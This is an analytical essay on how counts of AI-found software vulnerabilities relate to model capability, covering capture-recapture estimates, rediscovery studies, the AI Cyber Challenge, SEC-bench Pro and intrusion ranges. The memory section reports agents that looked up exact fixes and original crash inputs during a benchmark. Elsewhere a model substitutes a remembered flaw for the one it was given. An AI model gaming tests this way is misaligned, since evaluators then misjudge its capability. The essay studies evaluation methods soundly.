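Maintainers usually fix flaws as people report them, so a later searcher can't find them again. Geer describes a method for this situation, called removal-capture. If each hunt catches the same fraction *p* of the animals still in the pond and keeps them, then *n*₁ = *pN* and *n*₂ = *p*(*N* − *n*₁). Solving for *N* gives

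$$N = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

In Geer's example, the hunts catch 78 and 57 frogs, so the pond originally held about 290. A sharper fall between catches suggests that fewer frogs remain.

Aggarwal and Singh (2026), who both work for HackerOne, use this formula in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* to argue that vulnerabilities are dense. They give a hypothetical example in which two human teams find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities, which implies a total of 320. An AI system then finds 800 and 720, which implies a total of 8,000. They conclude that the flaws were always there and that earlier searchers lacked the ability to find them.

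In their example, if the code really held 8,000 flaws, the formula's estimate from the human teams' results was 1/25 of the true number, because those teams could find only some kinds of flaw. The AI system's estimate could be too low for the same reason. In the example with 10 easy and 90 hard flaws, removal-capture and Lincoln–Petersen both give 22.

They cite Mythos Preview's success at writing exploits for Firefox, but that test is irrelevant here because it started from flaws that someone had already found. The 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox are better evidence for their view, because they show that the browser had many more flaws than its earlier rate of fixes suggested. But they don't show whether 30 or 30,000 more remain. The formula can't estimate the number, because the second search found more flaws than the first.

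curl gives an example of how badly the formula can fail on real releases. Its maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June and nine in September, which implies an original stock of 36 and nine still to find. In October they fixed 22 more. The searches had not been of equal effort, and some of the October flaws were probably in newer code.

In a later column (USENIX, 2019), Geer cited a figure from Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, which was finding 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that density, the 178,000 lines of curl that Mythos Preview scanned would have held about 18 vulnerabilities, but searchers have already found at least 32.

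Whether flaws look sparse or dense may therefore depend on who is looking. Schneier (2024), in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, imagined AI tools removing "all the easily findable vulnerabilities" before software ships, and specified that some would remain. Flaws in that software would look sparse to anyone using those tools, but someone with a better model might still find many.

### Rediscovery before the current models

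Researchers tried to measure overlap long before AI systems could find many flaws, mainly because governments wanted to know whether a vulnerability they kept secret would stay secret. Two groups published estimates in 2017.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed data on just over 200 exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY. They checked which of the vulnerabilities other people had since found and made public. They divided the 14 years into intervals and, after each one, removed the vulnerabilities that had become public, as the owner of a real stockpile would. Others disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Without these removals, the share disclosed over the whole period was about 40%.

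In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software projects' own records to count the serious vulnerabilities that at least two different parties had each reported.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

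Herr and his co-authors revised these figures because an earlier version had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database. That label also covered repeated reports from one person and reports that Google's automatic fuzzing system had filed twice, so they rechecked the Chrome duplicates by hand. They still counted flaws that both Google's fuzzer and an outsider had found, since attackers can use fuzzers too.

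The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled private group, BUSBY, had found. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into working attacks, and its members may have looked for different flaws than public bug hunters did and used different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that any two parties had both found, in popular software where companies pay for reports. They also had a much larger sample and published their data, while BUSBY's data remain secret.

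The gap may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart also tracked 127 exploits from the day BUSBY found each flaw, and a quarter had become public within about a year and a half, a faster rate than 5.76% a year. The 5.76% figure is a median over calendar years for a stockpile that included older flaws, which may explain part of the difference.

Both methods probably miss some overlap. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the BUSBY figures cover public disclosure, while critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and say nothing. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, which mostly stop once a patch appears because people gain little by reporting a flaw that has a published fix. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for the 2014 Heartbleed flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other.

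Other duplicates may not have been fully independent. Herr and colleagues concede that they don't know how independent the discoveries in their data were, because one researcher's published finds can show others where to look. For example, several of the Android duplicates are related to a widely publicised 2015 flaw in the Stagefright media library, though Herr and colleagues count them as independent rediscoveries. When publicity guides later searchers, it raises the overlap without shrinking the stock of flaws.

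You can't use a rediscovery rate to estimate how many flaws remain without knowing how many people were searching. A rate of 12.7% could mean that one other person was searching and had a 12.7% chance of finding any given flaw, or that 100 equally good people were searching and each had about a 0.14% chance.

### Collisions between AI searchers

AI systems have begun to find the same flaws as each other. AISLE (2026) describes a case in OpenSSL, where part of the encryption code for certain Intel-type processors could read past the end of its data. AISLE reported the flaw on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix that OpenSSL used. Anthropic's Alex Gaynor later reported it independently. AISLE thinks he probably used Mythos Preview, but this is a guess.

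AISLE (2026) mentions another flaw in the same April release that researchers at the security company Praetorian, Seoul National University and Tencent had also reported. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) reports that AISLE found all 12 flaws in the January OpenSSL release, and that someone else reported one of them 33 days after AISLE did. At least three of the 19 flaws in the two releases therefore had more than one finder, compared with two of 57 in the data from 2014 to 2016. This might mean that AI searchers overlap more, but the numbers are tiny, the older records are incomplete, and some of the other finders may not have used AI.

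Anthropic's ledger contains more possible collisions. In September, Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He doesn't say how many findings had been published by then. If the published findings were the 202 marked as fixed, the 18 would be about 9% of them.

Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries. A programmer who rewrites code can remove a flaw without noticing it. Ablon and Bogart had enough such cases to give them a separate category, "code refactor", which they didn't count as collisions. To tell rediscoveries from accidental fixes, someone would have to read each patch and the discussion around it.

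Anthropic's delays in reporting flaws also raise the share that others find first, because they give other people more time to search. In June, Garrity calculated that the company would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its previous rate, and expected other AI-assisted researchers to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

### What a high or low overlap implies

Ablon and Bogart noted that a low overlap can mean either that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are very hard to find. They also pointed out that searchers who use the same techniques could share many findings even if the flaws are deeply buried. For a claim about capability, the possibilities look like this:

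| Overlap | Possible cause | What it implies about the model |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both searchers found most of a small stock | High recall |
| High | Both found the easy flaws and missed the rest | Little, because many others could have found them |
| High | Both have similar training or followed the same public clues | Little |
| Low | Each found a small part of a large stock | Low recall, however large the count |
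| Low | They searched different code or looked for different kinds of flaw | Nothing until they search the same code for the same things |
| Low | The model found hard flaws that the other searcher could not | High capability, if the model also found most of the other searcher's flaws |

Results from two searchers can't show which row applies. They provide three counts: flaws only the first found, flaws only the second found, and flaws both found. The Lincoln–Petersen method uses all three to estimate the stock and the two recalls, so no data remain to test whether the searches were independent. Three searchers provide seven counts, enough to show whether one pair agrees unusually often. Flaws that all three are bound to miss still do not appear in any of these counts.

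Geer proposed at least three independent tests of the same target. For AI systems, three different kinds of tester would help most, such as a language model, a fuzzer and a team of human auditors, because they are less likely to share blind spots than three language models.

Mozilla could run a cheaper test on Firefox by giving Mythos Preview a version from before it fixed the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found. The test would use the harness and budget that produced the 271, and it would work only if the model hadn't seen the fixes in training. If the model found 20 of the 22, its recall on those flaws would be 91%, which would suggest a total of about 300 flaws, including the 271. If it found five, its recall would be 23% and the total about 1,200. The 22 were probably among the easier flaws to find, so recall across all flaws would be lower in both cases and the total higher. The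 result would also apply only to the parts of the browser that Opus 4.6 had searched.

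## Tests in which the vulnerabilities are known

Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or curl contains, but testers can build a benchmark from code in which they already know some of the flaws. They give every system the same code and the same limits on time and money, then check its findings against the list of known flaws to see which it missed and calculate its recall on them. They can also include reports they know to be wrong and count how many the system accepts. A count of findings from the field provides neither these measurements nor equal test conditions.

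### Planted, restored and described flaws

Testers can insert new flaws into real software, or use an older version that still contains a flaw that was later fixed, as in HoF-Bench. They can also describe a known flaw to the system and ask for an input that triggers it. These designs differ in how much searching the system has to do.

| Design | What the system receives | What it tests | Main weakness |
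|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Real code with new flaws in it | Search and proof | The flaws may not resemble natural ones |
| Restored flaws | An old version of the code, often with the relevant files named | Search within the named area, and proof | The model may have read about the flaws |
| Described flaws | The code and a description of the flaw | Proof, with little search | The description may give away the location |

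CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, describes the flaws to the model being tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEC-bench Pro* that these descriptions can name the vulnerable function. A high score then shows that a model can turn a description into a crash, which it must be able to do to prove its findings, but not that it can find the flaw unaided.

The SEC-bench Pro benchmark recreates 344 past flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The AI system is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, but not the flaw's exact location or the input that originally triggered it. It still has to search, though far less than if it were scanning a whole browser.

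Hints like these can greatly raise a system's score. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested AI systems on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. At the hardest level, a system received only the application's address. At easier levels, it was also told which pages were vulnerable, and then the type of each flaw. The best system, GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex, exploited 16.1% of the flaws at first and 33.0% with more concrete hints about where to look and perhaps what to look for. It still failed on two thirds of the flaws, so knowing where to look was only part of the difficulty.

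### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest test with planted flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects in C and Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on past ones, so that no AI model could have seen them in training. (Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.)

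DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final. DARPA (2024) gives the number of flaws found and patched in the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found along the way | 1 | 18 |

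DARPA presents the rise from 37% to 86% as an advance in the technology. Much of it probably was, but conditions were equal only within each round. The software had changed between the rounds, and the finalists could run their systems on ordinary cloud servers instead of in a tightly restricted environment.

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%, and later corrected the 70 to 63. DARPA's own podcast still uses the old total. According to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report credits the 77% to "an AI agent", but it was the joint result of all seven systems. Zhang and colleagues' results for each flaw imply that no single system found more than 40 of the 63.

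The cost per flaw is a better figure to compare with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, than the average of about $152 per task that DARPA uses. According to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a task could be proving a flaw, patching it, assessing somebody else's report or grouping related results. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. This overstates the cost of finding a flaw, because the money also paid for patches.

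### Measuring false alarms

The organisers also tested whether the systems could recognise a mistaken report. They sent the systems 13 reports in the style of a code scanner, eight valid and five invalid. Team 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged ten correctly and Shellphish's judged nine. Team Atlanta's system, which won the competition, accepted two of the invalid reports. Such a test is hard to run in the field because people first have to establish which reports are wrong.

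The scoring was lenient towards errors. If a share *r* of a team's submissions on a challenge was accurate, the organisers multiplied its score by

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

A team with half its submissions wrong therefore lost only about 6% of its score. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments without inviting spam, but a maintainer who has to read every report is unlikely to be so forgiving. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, compared with 91% of Team Atlanta's, and even this mild penalty moved Theori from second place to third. (The accuracy figures cover patches and other submissions as well as claimed flaws.)

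### What the planted flaws were like

Zhang and colleagues checked how hard the planted flaws were by running an ordinary fuzzer on them, with no language model. They ran it only on the test programs through which each flaw could be reached, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Combining this with DARPA's total of 54 gives the joint recall of the seven systems on the easier and harder flaws:

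| | Planted flaws | Found by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer could find them | 34 | 32 (94%) |
| Fuzzer could not find them | 29 | 22 (76%) |

The 22 are the best evidence of what language models added. In one case, a system had to construct a PDF file with an embedded form to make the program reach the faulty code. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the system received a recent change to the project and had to find the flaw that the change had introduced. The changes containing planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code therefore overstates how much code the systems had to search to find many of the flaws.

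Most of the flaws the fuzzer found were in C programs. The organisers deliberately made some of them easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the ability to tell similar crashes apart. They put five versions of the same error into one function of shadowsocks, a networking tool. A few flaws elsewhere were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking game.

Planted flaws also haven't been through the testing that natural flaws have. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed many of these projects for years, so the natural flaws left in them are mostly ones that fuzzers miss. Fuzzing had already removed the easy flaws from this code, and the organisers added new ones, so the 86% can't be taken as the systems' recall on the natural flaws.

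The ranking also did not reflect ability alone. Trail of Bits's and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final, and a fault kept Team Atlanta's system from attempting any challenge in one Java project. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, but five of the seven spent less than a quarter of their language-model budget. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

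### Telling a known flaw from a new one

In a benchmark with restored flaws, a crash doesn't prove that the system found the intended flaw, because the input may have triggered some other error. CyberGym therefore runs each input on the software before and after the repair. If the program crashes before the repair and not after, the input counts as a success.

This sensible rule can reject correct answers. Lee and colleagues give the example of a known memory error in the Linux kernel's network filter. A model's input triggered that error in the vulnerable version and did nothing in the latest version. But the input also crashed the version with only the original repair, because of a closely related bug that programmers fixed later, so the before-and-after rule would have marked the answer wrong.

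SEC-bench Pro runs each input on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the one with the original fix, and the latest. A language model then compares the evidence with what the testers know about the flaw. If the latest version also crashes, the input may have exposed a flaw that nobody had reported.

The choice of rule changes the scores considerably. This table applies three rules to the same answers.

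| System and target | Any crash counts | Before-and-after rule | After manual checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, V8 (103 flaws) | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| Opus 4.6, V8 (103 flaws) | 42 | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5, Linux (137 flaws) | 116 | 52 | 106 |

On V8, the two models look almost equal under the before-and-after rule, but after checking, GPT-5.5 has more than twice as many successes. The language-model judge agreed closely with the manual checks, and 99.1% of the results it accepted were correct, though the same researchers built the judge and did the checking. They used a strict form of the before-and-after rule on browsers and a kernel, so these results don't show that CyberGym's own scores are wrong by as much.

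GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58%), and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, solved 13. Opus 4.6 solved 106 (31%), but reached its 90-minute limit on most tasks. On V8 it solved 61% of the tasks it finished, more than GPT-5.5's 48%. That comparison probably overstates Opus 4.6's relative performance, because the tasks a model finishes in time tend to be easier.

### A check on the overlap method

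SEC-bench Pro has a known number of flaws, so it can be used to test the overlap method from the previous section. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 found 46 flaws and Opus 4.6 found 29, with 20 in common. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 46 × 29 / 20, or about 67 flaws, but the benchmark has 104 SpiderMonkey flaws. On V8, the two models found 49 and 23, with 21 in common, which gives an estimate of 54 when the true number is 103.

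In both cases the method would have missed a third to a half of the flaws, probably because both models tended to find the same easier ones. The error could be larger in a real codebase, where nobody has pointed the models to the right files.

### Incomplete answer keys

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found real flaws that the organisers had not known about. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, and daily.dev's *AIxCC Challenge Impact on Open Source Security*, a summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation, gives 27. DARPA published its figure while reports to the maintainers were still pending, which may explain why its count is lower.

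While building SEC-bench Pro and running its tests, Lee and colleagues also came across two unknown flaws in V8, and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws let an attacker escape a protective barrier inside the engine, and Google paid $20,000 for it. Liu and colleagues report new flaws from their web tests, including one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

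An answer key lists only some of the flaws in the code. Testers can still measure the share of listed flaws that a system finds, but they can't treat every other report as a false alarm. If a system reports 50 flaws and 30 match the key, the other 20 could all be mistakes or all be new discoveries. Someone has to check them by hand, as in the field. An automatic grader that marks them wrong would penalise the systems that find the most new flaws.

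Readers can also mistake results from planted flaws for field results. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements*, a page by one of the finalist teams, claims 28 vulnerabilities "in real-world projects", including six previously unknown ones. The projects were real, but the organisers had evidently planted the other 22 flaws. Other teams had also found four of the six previously unknown flaws.

### Memory and the ceiling

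Restored flaws are public, so a model may have read about them in training or may look them up during the test. In an early version of the SEC-bench Pro experiment, the agents had internet access, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. The records show agents opening the exact repair for a flaw and, in one case, downloading the original input that triggered it. In new runs without internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 106. The researchers had also tightened other rules, so we can't attribute the whole difference of 16 to looking up answers.

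One of those rules concerned privileges. An ordinary user can exploit many kernel flaws, but the earlier test had accepted demonstrations that worked only for an administrator. When Lee and colleagues replayed 73 of GPT-5.5's successes as an ordinary user, 49 failed. In the new runs, which enforced the correct privileges, the model solved 78 of the 98 tasks of this kind. The 49 demonstrations had failed largely because the model had taken an easier route that the earlier test allowed.

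A model without internet access can still use what it learned about a flaw in training. Testers can reduce this problem by adding flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and SEC-bench Pro's construction process is designed to take in new flaws as projects disclose them. Planted flaws avoid the problem until someone publishes them. DARPA has promised to release the challenges from its competition, and future models may then train on them.

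Benchmarks also lose their value when models solve nearly everything, as Mythos Preview did on most of those Anthropic was using. Near the maximum score, a large improvement looks small. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general programming. Leading models scored around 80% early in the year and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which the Forum considers only slightly above the existing trend. But Mythos Preview failed only 7% of the tasks, about a third of the earlier models' failure rate. A count of vulnerabilities found in real software has no such limit until the codebase starts to run out of flaws.

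### Whether benchmark rank predicts field results

There is very little direct evidence on whether the systems that do best on benchmarks also find the most flaws in the field. According to Carney, Team Atlanta's system won the AI Cyber Challenge and also found the most real flaws. This is weak evidence of a link, because the winner would have had about a one in seven chance of finding the most real flaws even if the two were unrelated. Both results also came from the same run on the same projects, so a system that crashed early would have done badly on both measures, whatever its ability.

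Even within the competition, the overall ranking was a poor measure of how well systems found flaws, because patches earned more points. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities but finished sixth, mainly because of a bug in the part that submitted its patches. The discovery score is better suited to predicting field counts, but it seems to include real flaws as well as planted ones. Theori's Java score was higher than planted flaws alone could have earned, so comparing the discovery score with the number of real flaws would be partly circular.

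Some finalists have kept searching for vulnerabilities since the competition. daily.dev reports that FuzzingBrain's system, which came fourth, later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. This shows that a system built for a benchmark can work outside it, but we can't tell whether the ranking held without comparable figures for the other six finalists.

Opus 4.6 has both a benchmark score and a field count for much the same software. In SEC-bench Pro, it solved 29 of the 104 tasks (28%) involving SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. It had already found 22 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, in a search that began with that engine. So a model can fail most of a benchmark and still produce an impressive field count, if the code contains enough flaws and the search is long enough. The two results can't be compared more closely, because the benchmark allowed 90 minutes per flaw and the Firefox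 search lasted two weeks.

### Running one system on both

Planted flaws can serve the same purpose as the bands on Geer's frogs. If a system's search finds 60% of the planted flaws and 30 new ones, the code should contain about 50 new ones in all, if they are as easy to find as the planted ones.

The planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were too easy to stand in for the real ones. The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones. If they had found the same share of both kinds, there would have been about 29 real flaws across all the projects, with only four left to find. Yet curl was one of those projects, and at least 23 of the vulnerabilities that its maintainers fixed in 2026 were already in the code during the competition. The competition's scope was also narrower, because the curl challenges covered only changes to the project and a flaw generally had to make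 the program fail visibly, which many of curl's later vulnerabilities don't do.

A better test would use restored flaws from the same project and of the same kinds as those people hope to find. Researchers would take two models, fix the harness and the budget, and have each search an old version with 100 known flaws and then the current version. They would give no hints about files in either search, and the same reviewers would judge all the findings. These invented results show how the two parts would inform each other:

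| | Restored flaws found, of 100 | New flaws found | Implied number of new flaws in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 12 | 40 |
| Newer model, if the gain carries over | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Newer model, if it doesn't | 60 | 12 | 20 |

In the second row, the newer model does twice as well on both parts, so the two models' results give the same estimate of the number of new flaws. In the last row, the newer model scores higher on the benchmark but makes no extra discoveries. Since the current version contains the same flaws whichever model searches it, the gap between the estimates of 40 and 20 would suggest that the newer model had remembered some of the restored flaws, or had improved only at finding kinds of flaws that are now rare in the code.

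With numbers this small, luck could also explain part of the gap, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several projects. Including more models would show whether the benchmark and the field searches rank them in the same order.

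## Which capability claims a count can support

People cite vulnerability counts to support four kinds of claim. An existence claim is that an AI system can find some kind of flaw at all. A rate claim is about how often the system succeeds, or what each success costs. A comparison claim ranks the system against another system or human experts, and a pace claim is about how quickly AI systems are improving. One well-documented finding in hardened software (software with strong protections against attack) can establish an existence claim, but no unadjusted total can establish any of the other three.

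### Showing that a system can do something

In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL and built an attack that forged certificates. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. If the details hold up, this case alone shows that the model can find a serious flaw in well-regarded cryptographic code. A thousand similar cases would add little support for that claim, but they would matter a great deal for estimating how often the model succeeds.

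An existence claim can still be wrong if the model relied on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model was given a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and had to turn it into an attack. Astra failed to do so, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. This isn't evidence that Astra could exploit the flaw it was given.

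The exact target matters too. In another test, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. If the test had ended after 29 hours, it would have supported an existence claim only for the weakened build.

### Rates and costs

Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, reports both in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber test gives a model real software or hardware with no planted flaw and a security goal, such as running code on a database server. Astra met the goal in 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol met it in 34 (15%).

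| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each elite challenge would still fail all seven about one time in 20. The 38% measures how often the model met a challenge's goal, not how often it found a new flaw, because some challenges could be solved with a flaw that was already public.

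Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming both models have the same price per token. Someone deciding which model to buy would need to redo the calculation with the actual prices.

### Comparisons with other systems and with people

A claim that compares two models needs a matched test, which Mozilla's two Firefox searches did not provide, and it has to name the exact version of each model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the public argument over Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to confusion about versions. Some people who called the two models equal were right about an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

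Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI turned to counts because models were already scoring near the maximum on every suitable benchmark it knew of for finding flaws. Serious CVEs from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and Epoch AI concluded that the rise might come from higher spending. It also inferred from curl that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. That inference relies too heavily on one scan, which missed at least 31 flaws that people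 later found in the same code.

Comparisons with human experts are usually even less rigorous. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. A fair test would give a human team the same code and deadline, and would include the cost of computing and of the staff who ran the models. Cloudflare considered Mythos Preview's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but that rate doesn't measure how many flaws each would miss. It is also hard to separate what the models contributed from what the people using them did. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers worked with the models.

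### Pace

To measure how fast models are improving, researchers have to give successive models the same tasks under the same limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with security tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and works out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold per year. In November 2025 the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth per year. Leaving out any single model changes the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

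Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI can't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Counts from real software are much worse suited to tracking capability over time than counts from a fixed test. The Firefox totals of 22 and 271 came from releases eight weeks apart, so treating them as a measure of capability would imply that it doubles about every 15 days. Even if the searches had involved equal effort, Firefox couldn't serve as a fixed test, because the flaws found in one search are fixed before the next.

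### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an intrusion

A searcher has found a flaw once they know what the mistake is and what triggers it. To build an exploit, they must also make the program do something useful to an attacker. ExploitBench divides this work into five tiers for flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to reach the faulty code, make it misbehave, gain limited control over the engine's memory, extend that control to the whole process, and finally run instructions of its choice. A model could make the faulty code misbehave for every flaw without ever managing to run its own instructions.

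An attacker that can run its own code on a target may still not get far. Irregular reports that Astra did so by exploiting a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's sandbox was turned off for the test. Against an ordinary installation, the attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

An intrusion takes a longer series of steps, in which the attacker has to explore the network, move between machines and recover from mistakes. The attacker may never need a new flaw, because organisations are often slow to patch known ones.

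Models can improve at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different speeds. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's results, Sol scored 79.1% and Astra 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, where a model has to find and trigger flaws in browser engines. In a test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, Sol scored 11.5% and Astra 39.0%. Part of the contrast is because Sol's higher score on SEC-bench Pro left less room for improvement, though the share of failures there still fell by 30%. But a reader who saw only the discovery scores would miss most of the change in what the model can do to a browser.

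Axios reports that XBOW tested Mythos Preview and found it extremely powerful at auditing source code but less powerful at validating exploits. Anthropic also quotes XBOW as calling the model a significant step up over all existing models on a web exploit benchmark. Both can be true if Mythos Preview is better than other models at exploiting web flaws but even better at auditing code.

The abilities also affect each other's measurements. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reports few false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. A model that gets better only at exploitation could therefore produce more confirmed findings without detecting any more flaws.

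AISI measures intrusion separately, on simulated company networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

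Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. Such small differences are weak evidence of which model is better. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a given model would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. The average number of steps completed is probably more informative, because it also uses the unfinished attempts.

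These results are evidence about success rates and how models compare, because AISI counted the failures and used the same network each time. They apply to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has access. The ranges have no active defenders, and the models face no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI's tests are also mainly evidence about intrusion. In May, Schneier cited AISI's evaluation as showing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's shorter puzzles require a model to find weaknesses, but only in small, self-contained systems, so they don't show how the two models would compare on a codebase the size of Firefox. Finding 271 flaws in a browser also doesn't show that a model can take over a company's network.

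### Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed to have used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, many of them critical, with some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities".

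Anthropic gave two main reasons for limiting the release. It wanted defenders to start securing important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available, and it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The programmer Simon Willison quoted its plan to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. He found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play", but a company can benefit from publicity about a real risk.

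The count seems to have mattered less to the company's decision to release the model carefully than to the announcement. Cheng and colleagues describe the jump in exploit development as one of the main motivations for that decision. They were most worried that the model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine these into a complete one. That worry would have been much the same if the model had found 300 flaws instead of thousands.

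flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, points out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days at all. The post treats this as a reason to distrust the announcement. But the omission would also make sense if the total had played little part in Anthropic's assessment. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the company hasn't said how it weighed the evidence.

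### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, with no human help, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies a number of flaws, and "many" in the first refers to systems.

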